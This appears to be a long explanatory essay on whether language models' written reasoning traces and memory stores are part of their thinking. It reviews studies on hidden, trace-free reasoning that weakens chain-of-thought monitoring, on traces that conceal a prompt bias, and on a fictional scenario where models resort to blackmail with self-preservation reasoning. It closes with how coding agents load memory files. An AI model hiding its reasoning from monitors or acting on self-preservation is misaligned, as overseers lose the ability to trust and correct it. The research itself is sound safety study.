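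A separate test produced a similar result. The blog post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses tasks from an earlier project called Think Fast to estimate Astra's 50% time horizon without chain of thought (CoT). The 50% time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The estimate is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, so few were hard enough to show where it starts to fail. The post gives AISI's own estimate as 30 minutes instead of 40, a small difference given this uncertainty.

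The speed of the change is easier to establish than the exact figure. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, Think Fast gave a median forecast that horizons without written steps could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the low end of Astra's estimated range is above 7 minutes.

A problem that takes a person 40 minutes doesn't necessarily require 40 minutes of unwritten step-by-step reasoning from a model. A student works through one idea at a time, tries approaches that fail and checks the algebra. A network can explore many approaches in parallel and may recognize a type of problem from training, so it could solve the same problem with a fairly short chain of dependent steps. The 40-minute figure shows that the model no longer needs a trace for many problems that people find hard, but it doesn't measure how deep the model's hidden computation is.

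There are signs that Astra's hidden computation is also deeper. The blog post reports that Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as following a chain of references through a lookup table, where each entry gives the location of the next. These tasks are more like the cups than like a search through many combinations.

### Pretraining, architecture and the reported design of Astra

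Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied which stages of development improve this ability. One factor was the perplexity of the base model, meaning the model after it has learned to predict text and before further training. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts. If it gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*-th token of a test text with *N* tokens, then:

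perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ* )

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without a trace, as do models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models instead increased models' control over what they write in their traces. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but conclude that traces will become less useful to overseers as models become more intelligent.

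draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that the two go together, and argues that all the leading companies should publish how their base models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without written steps. A likely reason for the link is that a base model makes each prediction in a single pass. Textbooks and papers often leave out steps, so a model that can predict the number after "it follows that *x* =" has to do some of the missing work internally. Every improvement in predicting such passages is then also an improvement in reasoning without writing. If this is right, developers can't easily avoid the effect, because better prediction is the main aim of pretraining.

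An architectural change could have a more direct effect. draganover cites a report in The Information that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Running an 80-layer stack three times gives a chain of up to 240 layers with nothing written down between them, and roughly triples the opaque serial depth. If the number of loops is fixed, the theorems still apply, because the depth doesn't grow with the problem. But the limit may be very high. In the cup problem, a network with room for 10 rounds of combining can follow about 1,000 swaps, while one with room for 30 could in principle follow about a billion.

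OpenAI has acknowledged Astra's ability to reason without writing it down more plainly than the design behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, which includes an evaluation by AISI. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that AISI's tests found Astra "can solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning", according to The Stack, a technology news site. The summary of Wang and colleagues' study says that some architectural changes help models reason without a trace, but it doesn't specify the changes or mention Astra.

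The proofs and the measurements both suggest that the agent with the three invoices probably didn't need to write "$50,500". Adding three amounts, taking 3% and subtracting is shallow enough for a fixed-depth circuit, and a model that solves competition problems without writing out steps has more than enough capacity for it. The agent may still have used the written figure, as Inga might look up an address she already remembers.

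## Experiments that alter a scratchpad or read the model's state alongside it

To find out whether a model relies on its written steps, researchers alter the text of those steps and see whether the answer changes. They also read the model's internal activations as it writes to estimate when it settles on an answer, and compare that with what it has written by then.

### Four ways to interfere with a trace

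*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed four tests that later studies have adapted. The simplest cuts the trace short and makes the model answer at once. If the model gives the same answer as it did with the full trace, it didn't need the text after the cut to reach that answer. If the answer changes, the missing text contributed something, although it may have been only a single sentence near the end that mattered.

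A researcher can put an error into one step of the scratchpad, such as $51,500 for $50,500, and let the model continue. If the answer changes, the model probably used the scratchpad. If it doesn't, the model may not have used that step, or it may have corrected the error.

In the paraphrase test, a second model rewords the beginning of the trace without seeing the question, and the first model continues from the new wording. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the original wording carried information beyond its ordinary meaning. A model that used "Tuesday" as a private code for an order of the cups should become less accurate, because the paraphrase would probably destroy the code.

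The last test replaces the trace with filler, such as rows of dots, to find out whether the model needed the trace's content or only its length. Comparing the model's performance with filler to its performance with no trace shows whether the extra room for computation helped.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a shorter version of the filler test, in which a single "..." replaces the whole trace. If the answer stays the same, the paper counts the trace as unfaithful, meaning that the trace misdescribes how the model reached its answer. A single "..." adds almost no room for computation, so this version mainly tests the effect of removing the trace. The scoring is also too strict. A network that adds three invoices internally and then writes out the same sum would fail, even though its report is true. Lanham and colleagues warn that reasoning written after the conclusion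 is settled can still be faithful.

Lanham and colleagues ran their tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. On three sets of school science questions, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but on algebra word problems it did so more than 60% of the time. Filler didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing barely reduced it. On addition problems, larger models relied less on the trace, and models of the same size relied on it less when the sums were easier. In the same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model could follow a bias in its prompt while its trace gave a different reason for the answer. The traces in Lanham's study averaged four sentences. Current reasoning models write far longer ones, which leaves more text whose role is uncertain.

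### Where the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the commitment point, the place in a trace after which the answer no longer changes. They tested three open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence, measured as the probability it gave to the first token of an answer.

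To decide when a model has a definite guess, they set a threshold halfway between its confidence with no trace, *p*₀, and its confidence with the full trace of *n* sentences, *p*ₙ:

threshold = *p*₀ + ½(*p*ₙ − *p*₀)

If a model's confidence is 0.2 without the trace and 0.9 with all of it, the threshold is 0.55. A confidence of 0.5 after the fifth sentence then counts as no guess. A confidence of 0.7 counts as a final guess if the answer matches the one the model gives after the full trace, and as an intermediate guess if it doesn't.

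The commitment point is the sentence that raises confidence in the answer the most. In gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the model usually settled on its answer in one step. Gemma often reached the commitment point after only 13–23% of the trace's tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. By this measure, the rest of the trace came after the answer had settled. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that the reasoning process produces them but they have no effect on it.

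The steps before the commitment point did matter. Models often made one or more intermediate guesses and then abandoned them, and traces with such guesses were more than twice as long as traces without them. Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on a 2025 mathematics competition, changing each by up to 5. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the commitment point, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the later numbers. When they altered half of the numbers in either part, the figures were 27% and 72%.

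This comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The experiment that altered the earlier numbers also removed everything after the commitment point, so the model had no later text to recover from. When half of the later numbers were wrong, more than a quarter of the answers changed. The model was still reading text it didn't need, perhaps because some of those numbers restated the answer.

A step also isn't necessarily idle just because removing it changes nothing. Many of the later sentences recheck earlier work, and a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer as it was. A bookkeeper who adds the invoices again and gets the same total has not wasted her time, because she would have caught an error if there had been one. To learn whether a model's checks work the same way, a researcher has to insert a mistake and see whether the model catches it. Scalena and colleagues accept that the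 later text may have other uses, such as supporting follow-up questions.

They discarded the trace for every question the model could answer correctly without one, so their percentages apply only to problems where the trace helped. If the agent can work out the supplier's $1,000 overpayment without writing anything, they would have discarded its trace.

### Reading the model's internal state

Cutting a trace short shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal values, can estimate that answer without interrupting the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's and gpt-oss-120b's final answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared the probes with forced early answers and with a monitor, another language model that judged whether the trace so far had indicated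 an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that relies mainly on recall, the probes were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved as the trace went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the two rates of improvement, where a difference near 0 means the probes and the monitor improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two tests was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227. The researchers call the text "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but writes as if it were still working it out.

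Scalena and colleagues found that the commitment point depended more on model family than on task difficulty. The two studies may disagree partly because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer without a reasoning trace, which would have included many of the easy ones.

Words such as "wait" suggest that a model is reconsidering. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realizations almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in the predicted answer. Scalena and colleagues found such words about equally common before and after the commitment point. Both findings can be true because the first concerns whole responses. Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results when they tested whether the backtracking and the shift happened at the same step. So "wait" is some evidence that the model was uncertain at some stage, but the word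 alone doesn't show whether the model is uncertain when it writes it.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks. At each step, they passed the network's internal values through its output layer, as if it had to produce a token immediately, and read off the probability of the correct answer. They counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3, and checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the trace yet.

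The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on a test of knowledge and reasoning to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task. In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the internal answer had stabilized but the model kept writing. Replacing the text of these steps hardly changed accuracy, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more.

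An agreement rate of 61.9% doesn't mean the other 38.1% of steps were misleading, since a person who can see where a calculation is heading still writes the result last. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it would count a model that had firmly settled on a wrong answer as undecided.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Li, Yang and colleagues tested for this by removing the part of the internal values that pointed toward the answer token. In the most affected case, a 32-billion-parameter model on the planning task, this switched 55% of answers between right and wrong. That figure comes from only 20 problems and the strongest of several settings, but it suggests that the internal signal helped produce the answer.

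### Correct answers with wrong traces

None of these tests checks whether the written reasoning is correct. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial school mathematics problems for which software can check the arithmetic in every step and whether the step uses the right quantities. If two invoices were for the same amount, a trace that added one twice and left out the other would get the right total, but a check of this kind would reject it.

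Researchers trained small, 124-million-parameter models on correct traces for problems of up to 15 operations. On new 15-operation problems, 0.5% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. On 23-operation problems, 31.6% of the correct answers did. In about half of those invalid traces, a reader could find a mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

They also trained models on damaged traces. When they scrambled together the words of the first 10% of sentences, the model solved 98.5% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 98.8% for the model trained on clean traces, even though none of its own traces was valid. With 30% of sentences scrambled, the model still solved 74.9%, three times as many as a model trained to answer without a trace. A model trained on traces from unrelated problems did slightly worse than the one with no trace.

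So a trace can help a model reach the answer without being a sound argument for it. Puduppully and colleagues did not test whether the answers depended on the invalid steps. They also warn against extrapolating directly from small models to leading ones.

The mismatch may also depend on how long a model has been trained. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained small models on tasks such as comparing and sorting. Partway through training, the models began to often give correct answers with wrong traces, but this became rarer as they learned to follow the steps.

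Another of their tasks required looking up a chain of facts, such as a person's employer, the city of its headquarters, and the country that city is in. Models that wrote the steps answered every test question about unfamiliar names correctly, while models that gave only the answer got none right. A 12-layer network could in principle follow a chain of two lookups without writing the steps, so this result reflects what the models learned to do, whereas the proofs about written steps concern what no network of that kind could do.

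### Steps that steer the rest of the trace

Forced early answers can miss the importance of a plan. If a model writes "find the total, then look for discounts" and has to stop there, it can't yet give the answer, so the plan seems to have contributed nothing. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this problem by letting the model finish. For each sentence *S*, they generate 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from the point just before it. Among the second set, they keep the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning, and define:

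importance of *S* = *D*( answers without *S* ‖ answers with *S* )

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

They applied this to 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences, that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote for hard mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that returned to an earlier step, had more effect than sentences that carried out calculations. When the model was forced to answer early, the calculations had the most effect. Both results make sense if a plan largely determines which calculations follow. A calculation then helps the model reach the answer, but the model would probably have written that calculation anyway.

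This is good evidence that a trace affects the model's answer. It is consistent with the findings about commitment points, because Bogdan and colleagues analyzed only the sentences before the model settled on an answer.

A model may repeat the content of a deleted sentence later in its reasoning, so *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resampled until the content stayed out of the whole trace. In a fictional scenario where four models often resort to blackmail, statements about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision. Plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. Sentences inserted from elsewhere usually changed behavior less than sentences the model could have written at that point, so tests with planted text may understate how much a trace affects behavior.

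Another of their experiments shows that a trace can shape an answer while omitting the reason for it. They gave a model questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favored it, and chose 40 traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the first part of each trace into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The written steps transmitted the bias, usually gradually. The model was therefore relying on these traces, even though they were poor reports of why it answered as it did.

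*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates the causal effect of each step in mathematical traces and finds that the few steps that influence the answer are often mixed in with useless ones, so a commitment point doesn't always separate the two.

### The argument that reasoning is latent

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should look for a model's reasoning in its internal states by default. Wang compares three hypotheses:

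- H1: reasoning takes place mainly in a sequence of internal states, and the trace expresses it only in part.
- H2: reasoning takes place mainly in the visible text.
- H0: most of the benefit comes from extra step-by-step computation, whatever form it takes.

Some evidence supports each hypothesis. For H1, probes can often find an answer before the trace states it, and researchers have improved models' reasoning by adjusting internal features without asking for a trace. For H2, some systems make the answer depend on a written plan or program. For H0, meaningless filler can sometimes provide much of a trace's benefit.

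Many experiments can't separate the effects of the text, the internal states and the amount of computation, because asking for a trace changes all three at once. Wang therefore compared methods that act on each of the three under the same compute budget. Methods that act on internal states did best on school mathematics, by 1.9 percentage points. Methods that act on the text led by 2.3 points on a task that required a written plan for retrieving documents. Methods that add computation led by 3.4 points on competition mathematics, and no method was clearly best at writing code.

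Wang also corrupted the trace while preserving the relevant internal state, and then did the reverse. Damaging the internal state did 4.9 points more harm than damaging the trace on the school mathematics, but damaging the trace did 1.9 points more harm on the task with the required plan. Wang therefore concedes that a trace can be "a constitutive and monitorable part of reasoning" when a task requires written intermediate steps.

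These margins are small and support a weaker claim than the one in the title. H1 and H2 are also more compatible than the comparison suggests. A written number affects later steps only by changing the network's internal states, and on long enough problems those states depend on what the model wrote earlier. Wang's evidence for calling a trace constitutive is that success depends on it, which doesn't answer the coupling objection.

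### Which direction the experiments test

Mutual manipulability, which Kaplan took from Craver as a test for parts, requires evidence that changing the part changes the behavior of the whole, and vice versa. Most of these experiments work from the bottom up, changing the trace to see whether the answer changes. It does for many steps before the commitment point, but for many later steps it doesn't.

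There is much less top-down evidence. Asking a different question changes the trace, but it would also change a trace that merely reported the reasoning. Li, Yang and colleagues and Wang both altered internal states, but they report effects on the models' answers, not on the traces. Probes are a little like Mountcastle's recordings from monkeys, since researchers give the model a task and observe what happens inside it. They provide evidence about whether the internal states are part of the process, not whether the trace is.

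Two experiments come closer. In Macar and colleagues' study, the hint changed the trace, and the changed trace altered the answer even without the hint. Krickel's version of the test requires both links, but the researchers intervened on the prompt, not on the network's earlier processing. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the network from attending to one sentence and measured how the word probabilities in later sentences shifted. The shifts show that what a model writes next depends on how it processes what it has already written. Neither experiment altered a specific intermediate result inside the network to see whether the model would write a different figure.

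### Separating the steps in the invoice example

A single trace can therefore contain some steps that the answer depends on and others that it doesn't. Suppose the supplier agent writes the total, the discount and the amount owed, checks the total again, and then queries the ledger. An investigator could first give it the invoices, the discount note and the ledger figure and ask for an answer with no trace. If it reliably reports $1,000, it doesn't need any of the written lines, but it may still use them when they are there.

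She could then cut the trace after each line to see when the calculation settles. Until the ledger returns $49,985, she should ask for the amount owed rather than the final answer, because the agent can't yet know that the overpayment is $1,000. Scalena and colleagues didn't test agents that use tools, and they point out that a commitment point may not exist or may look different in such tasks.

Next, she could change one figure at a time and let the agent rewrite everything after it. Each change predicts a particular wrong answer:

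| Line in the trace | Altered figure | Overpayment reported if the agent relies on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Total billed: $50,500 | $51,500 | $30 |
| Discount: $1,515 | $1,415 | $900 |
| Amount owed: $48,985 | $48,885 | $1,100 |
| Second check of the total: $50,500 | $51,500 | $30, if it trusts the check over the first sum |

If the agent reports exactly $900 after the edit, it almost certainly used the changed discount. An unrelated wrong answer might only mean the edit confused it. If it still reports $1,000, she should read the rewritten lines to see whether it openly corrected the mistake. She should repeat each test many times, because the agent's choice of tokens is partly random.

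She could test how the lines depend on one another by changing the total again but keeping the later lines the same. If the agent reported $30 when it could rewrite those lines but now reports $1,000, the total affects the answer only through the discount and the amount owed.

The second check needs a separate test, since deleting it from a correct trace would probably change nothing. The investigator could introduce an error by putting $51,500 in the first sum, then compare runs where the agent may check its work with runs where she removes every check. If the agent recovers the right answer more often when it can check, the check helps correct errors even though it had no effect on the original answer.

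The last experiment requires access to the network's internal values, so she would need an open-weight model such as gpt-oss. She would look for the values that represent the total just before the model writes it, change them to represent $51,500, and see which figure the model writes. If it writes $51,500 and then reports $30, she has evidence for both of Krickel's links. To check that the altered values didn't affect the answer by another route, she could repeat the run, put $50,500 back on the page, and see whether the agent reports $1,000 again.

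## Experiments on memory files and external stores

A scratchpad holds text that the model wrote moments earlier, but a memory store may hold thousands of notes from past sessions, so the agent has to find the right one before using it. Two papers from 2026 treat this as a problem of extended cognition and test it on working agents. *The Library Theorem*, by Zachary Mainen, is about how a store is organized, and *Memory in the Loop*, by Yusuf Khan and Carlo Lipizzi, is about how quickly a store responds.

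### Finding one page among a thousand

Mainen treats the context window as a page of limited size and the store as a collection of such pages. The agent can read one page at each step. Suppose the company's notes on its suppliers fill 1,000 pages, and the 3% discount is recorded on one of them. An agent that knows nothing about what is on each page has to open pages until it finds the discount, which takes about 500 reads on average and 1,000 in the worst case.

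Now suppose the store has an index with a branching factor of 10, which means that each index page divides the suppliers into ten groups and points to a further page for each group. The first index page narrows 1,000 pages to 100, the second narrows them to 10, and the third identifies the page with the note. The agent then opens that page, so it needs at most 4 reads. For *N* pages and a branching factor of *b*:

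without an index: (*N* + 1)/2 reads on average

with an index: at most ⌈log_*b* *N*⌉ + 1 reads

The brackets mean rounding up. Rudolf Bayer and Edward McCreight described this kind of index in 1972, and Mainen applies it to agents that search their own notes. The saving increases if the store grows as the agent works. An agent that starts with an empty store, adds a page at each of 1,000 steps and looks up one page each time would need about 250,000 reads without an index and at most 4,000 with one.

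Mainen had GPT-4o-mini look up four-letter codes in a store with ten entries to a page. The codes were random, so the model couldn't have learned them in training. In one version, he shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages.

| Entries in the store | Median pages read, no index | Median pages read, correct index | Accuracy with the shuffled index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 94% |
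| 100 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| 200 | 9 | 1 | 74% |
| 500 | 21 | 1 | 58% |

With 500 entries, the model was right 94% of the time with either a correct index or no index, but it did much worse with a wrong one. Shuffling the index is the same kind of intervention as changing a figure in a scratchpad, and the drop in accuracy shows that the agent was relying on the index.

Mainen repeated some of the tests on GPT-5.4, which found the right code every time. Those tests didn't include the shuffled index, so a newer model might notice that the index was wrong and recover. When Mainen sorted the pages but provided no index, GPT-5.4 searched by repeatedly halving the range and found the entry among 500 in a median of 5 reads, while GPT-4o-mini lost track of where it was and needed 21. How much organization a store needs therefore depends partly on the model that reads it.

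The benchmark shows that a model can follow an index, and what happens when the index is wrong. It doesn't show that these agents needed external memory, because five hundred short codes would easily fit into either model's context window. The agents read one page at a time only because the experiment required it.

### Familiar content

In another version, the entries were one-sentence facts about English words, which the model had certainly seen in training. A two-level index listed the sections and the pages in each section. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 90% with 100 entries, but 27% with 200 and 43% with 500. In 22 of the 30 trials with 200 entries, it reached its limit of 100,000 tokens, and in most trials it never opened a page of facts. Mainen concludes that the model recognized the subject and answered from its training instead of consulting the store. This is the redundancy problem in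 practice, except that the model's own knowledge made it fail.

Familiar content can't fully explain the failure, which seems to have also required a longer procedure. With the same facts and a one-level index, accuracy was 100% with up to 200 entries and 90% with 500. In another version, the model could predict every answer because the entries had the form "Item 247: 247", but it still read exactly one page and gave the right answer in all 240 trials.

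Mainen recommends that language models build the indexes, which requires understanding what the notes are about, and that ordinary software use those indexes to retrieve the notes. That would prevent the model from bypassing the store, but the software would then do the retrieving, which brings back the agency problem. He also says the agent and the store can count as an extended system only if the store is "authoritative", meaning that the agent defers to it.

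His theorem assumes that a good index already exists. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) shows that agents can build and organize a lasting store that different readers can use, although the software could check only the structure of the notes and their references to evidence, not whether the notes were correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) shows that an agent can also make its store worse by reorganizing it. Agents often benefited from records of particular past episodes, but they did not reliably turn those records into general notes that stayed useful. When agents could choose whether to keep, delete or merge their records, they mostly kept them, and they did better than agents that had to merge.

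### How fast a store has to be

Clark and Chalmers required Otto's notebook to be always available and easy to use. Khan and Lipizzi turn this into a time limit. A store can serve as working memory, they argue, only if looking something up is cheap relative to a reasoning step, by which they mean one call to the model. If memory may take up at most a share β of the agent's total time, the number of lookups it can afford per step is:

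*f*_max = β/(1 − β) × *r*/*c*

Here *r* is the time a reasoning step takes and *c* is the time for one lookup, including the time to convert the query into the list of numbers used for searching. Suppose β is 10% and a step takes one second. If the store and the converter both run inside the agent's own process, a lookup takes 116.6 microseconds:

*f*_max = (0.1/0.9) × (1/0.0001166) ≈ 953

If both are across a network, a lookup takes about 312 milliseconds and *f*_max is 0.36, so the agent doesn't have time for even one lookup per step.

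Khan and Lipizzi apply the formula to people too. It allows roughly 0.6 to 2 lookups per step for someone who takes about a second over each deliberate step and 50 to 200 milliseconds to retrieve a memory. Otto takes seconds to find a page in his notebook, so they classify the notebook as extended long-term memory rather than working memory.

The threshold depends on the model's speed. A model that took 10 seconds over each step would have time for 3.6 lookups in the network store that was too slow for a one-second model. Khan and Lipizzi accept this consequence because they think working memory has always been relative to the speed of the process it serves. But it means a store could become part of an agent's working memory just because the developer switched to a slower model.

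To find out whether speed also affects what an agent does, they had two small GPT-5 models deal with 24 security alerts over four turns. Twelve of the alerts were reworded repeats of earlier ones, and the models could see only the last four exchanges. Before an agent investigated an alert, ordinary code checked a store of past investigations and blocked any repeat it found. These checks could take up no more than 100 milliseconds per turn. The researchers then added a delay to each lookup:

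| Added delay | Repeats investigated, GPT-5-nano | Repeats investigated, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 15 ms | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 7.2 | 7.2 |

These are averages over five sets of alerts. The bottom row follows largely from the design, because a 110-millisecond lookup exceeds the 100-millisecond budget, so the code never checked anything. Khan and Lipizzi point out that the store's answers were correct at every speed and only the number of checks changed. They also tried copying the store's contents into the prompt once at the start of each turn, a common practice in industry. The agents then investigated only 0.6 and 0.4 repeats on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result with the fast store, so a fast store was not the only good solution.

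In the main experiment, the models never read the store. They recognized about five of the 12 repeated alerts on their own, and the checking code caught the other seven. The agent remembered those seven only if its harness counts as part of it. If the agent is just the network, it forgot them, and another program stopped it from repeating the work.

### Agents that wrote to a store but hardly read it

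Khan and Lipizzi also report an experiment in which the models used the store themselves. Over six turns of planning a trip, a user mentioned five constraints, such as being vegetarian, and finally asked the agent to list them. The agent could see only the last four messages, so the constraints had disappeared from view by then. The researchers ran four GPT-5 models five times each under every condition:

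| What the agent had | Average number of constraints recalled, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0 for every model |
| A warning that earlier messages would disappear | 0 for every model |
| An instruction to restate every constraint in each reply | 5.0 for every model |
| Tools for saving to and searching a store | 3.6 to 4.8, depending on the model |
| The same tools, with code that skipped duplicate saves | 4.8 to 5.0, depending on the model |

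The store returned results in microseconds and never lost an item. But the agents saved as many as 17 items and read the store only once in each run, and the tool returned at most eight. Because the agents couldn't see what they had already saved, they stored the same constraint up to four times in different words, and the copies took up some of the eight places. Every constraint they missed was in the store but not among the items the tool returned.

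The researchers treat this as a counterexample to the idea that speed is enough. The store was fully available, but the agents used it too little to meet the notebook conditions. This was partly because the instructions told them to search the store when the user asked about earlier information, and the user asked only once. Instructions to search before every suggestion might have produced a much closer connection between the agents and the store.

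Code that silently skipped duplicate saves raised the score to five out of five in 18 of the 20 runs. The agents still searched only once, but the eight items now covered more of the constraints.

Restating the constraints worked perfectly without any store, even in a longer test of 25 turns. Its disadvantage was cost, since the model had to write the whole list again in every reply. By the end of the longer test, restating had cost 1.23 to 1.58 times as much as having no memory, compared with 1.00 to 1.26 times for the store with the duplicate check.

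The restated list is also more plausibly part of the agent's thinking than the store is. The model uses the list like a scratchpad, writing it, reading it on the next turn and writing it again. Heersmink considers this reciprocal flow of information the most closely integrated kind. The model also reads the list without having to search for it.

### Organization, speed and consultation

Mainen measures access to a store in pages read, while Khan and Lipizzi measure it in time. Each of their conditions applies only to some stores. A file with a single discount note needs no index, and an agent that looks up one discount per task can wait a tenth of a second for it. Both papers also require the agent to consult the store, a condition that applies to stores of any size or speed.

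The speed condition matters less when the model does its own searching. The model has to write a request, the harness runs it, and the model then has to process its context again along with the result. Khan and Lipizzi found that each such exchange added about 340 to 530 input tokens on three of their four models. If an exchange takes a second, it makes little difference whether the store itself takes 100 microseconds or 100 milliseconds, and the formula allows only about one lookup every nine steps. The fastest stores are most useful when the harness searches them without waiting for a request from the model.

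A model may not act on the right note even when it receives it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined 55 episodes from difficult tasks in which the retrieved text included the correct, most recent value. The agent acted on the value in 30 episodes and ignored it in 25, and better retrieval hardly changed that rate. Other agents rely on retrieved text even when it worsens their results. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Memorix*, tested agents on programming tasks that required a particular version of the software library Torch. The agents passed 75.6% of the tests with documentation for the right version, 71.1% with no documentation and 37.8% with documentation for other versions. Knowing from a log that a file was in the context is therefore not enough to tell whether the agent used it.

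Adams and Aizawa could accept all these measurements. A library catalogue may save a reader hundreds of trips to the shelves without being part of the reader's thinking, and making the catalogue faster wouldn't change that. Mainen writes that the file system partly constitutes the agent's capacity to reason, and that the model and the store together achieve savings that neither could alone. But a reader and a catalogue also achieve such savings together, so this doesn't answer the coupling objection.

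Khan and Lipizzi concede that no measurement of speed, reliability or closeness can show that a resource is part of a cognitive process. Their claim depends on the functionalist view that a resource's role determines whether it is part of one. On that view, if the context window counts as the agent's working memory, then so does a store that the agent can read and write within a step with almost no overhead, because it fills the same role. They add that readers who reject functionalism can still accept the engineering results.

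Mainen disputes even Khan and Lipizzi's starting point, because he thinks human working memory, with its rehearsal and control of attention, differs too much from a context window for the comparison to "carry weight". Khan and Lipizzi reply that they are comparing only the context window's place in the design of an agent. This repeats the disagreement between Rupert and Clark over how finely to describe the role of memory, which the experiments don't help to resolve.

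The conditions are more useful for ruling stores out, because a file the agent never opened played no part in its deliberation, whether or not the coupling objection is correct.

### How deployed agents load their notes

Coding agents commonly start with instruction files that people have written. Claude Code looks for files named CLAUDE.md in the working directory and every directory above it, joins them, and gives them to the model as a message after the system prompt. A file in a subdirectory loads only when Claude works on something there. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a similar procedure for Codex, which joins the files from the top of the project down to the current directory, up to a default total of 32 kibibytes.

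Anthropic describes these instructions as "context, not enforced configuration", so the model may fail to follow them. To block an action in every case, a developer has to write a hook, a program that the harness runs regardless of what the model decides.

A detail as small as a file's name can determine whether the instructions in it have any effect. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code nine tasks that each depended on one rule, and ran each task four times. With the rules in a file named CLAUDE.md, Claude Code followed eight of the nine in every run. When they renamed the file AGENTS.md, keeping the model and the text of the rules the same, it never followed three of those eight, because the version they tested didn't load files with that name. Current versions load AGENTS.md by default if there is no CLAUDE.md.

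Claude Code's auto memory works more like one of Mainen's indexes. Claude decides what to save and writes each note in its own topic file. A file named MEMORY.md lists what is stored where. At the start of every session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of this list, whichever comes first. It does not load a topic file until Claude opens it.

In the invoice example, MEMORY.md might contain a line saying that supplier discounts are in another file. The agent would then always know about the discount note, but it would have to open that file to learn the 3% rate. If the list had grown too long and the line was near the end, the agent might not know that the note existed. To prevent this, Claude Code prompts Claude to shorten the list when it passes the limit.

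An agent with Anthropic's memory tool has to request its notes, but according to Anthropic, the system automatically adds a prompt instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else. This gives the agent something like Otto's habit of reaching for his notebook, although the habit depends at least partly on that instruction.

Codex can also create memory files from earlier conversations, though this feature is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, a background process writes the files once a conversation has been idle long enough, and the harness can add them to later sessions. Developers can choose one model to extract the notes and another to combine them, so the notes may come from models that took no part in the original conversation. For rules that must always apply, OpenAI advises users to rely on AGENTS.md or the project's documentation instead.

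### Stores that several agents share

Agents can also share their notes. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores that appear to an agent as ordinary directories. A session can have up to eight stores, each either read-only or editable. Changes made in one session reach the other sessions that share the store. People can also edit the notes, or fill a store before any agent has run. A version history links each agent's changes to the session that made them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests combining a read-only store for a whole organization with separate, agent-editable stores for individual users.

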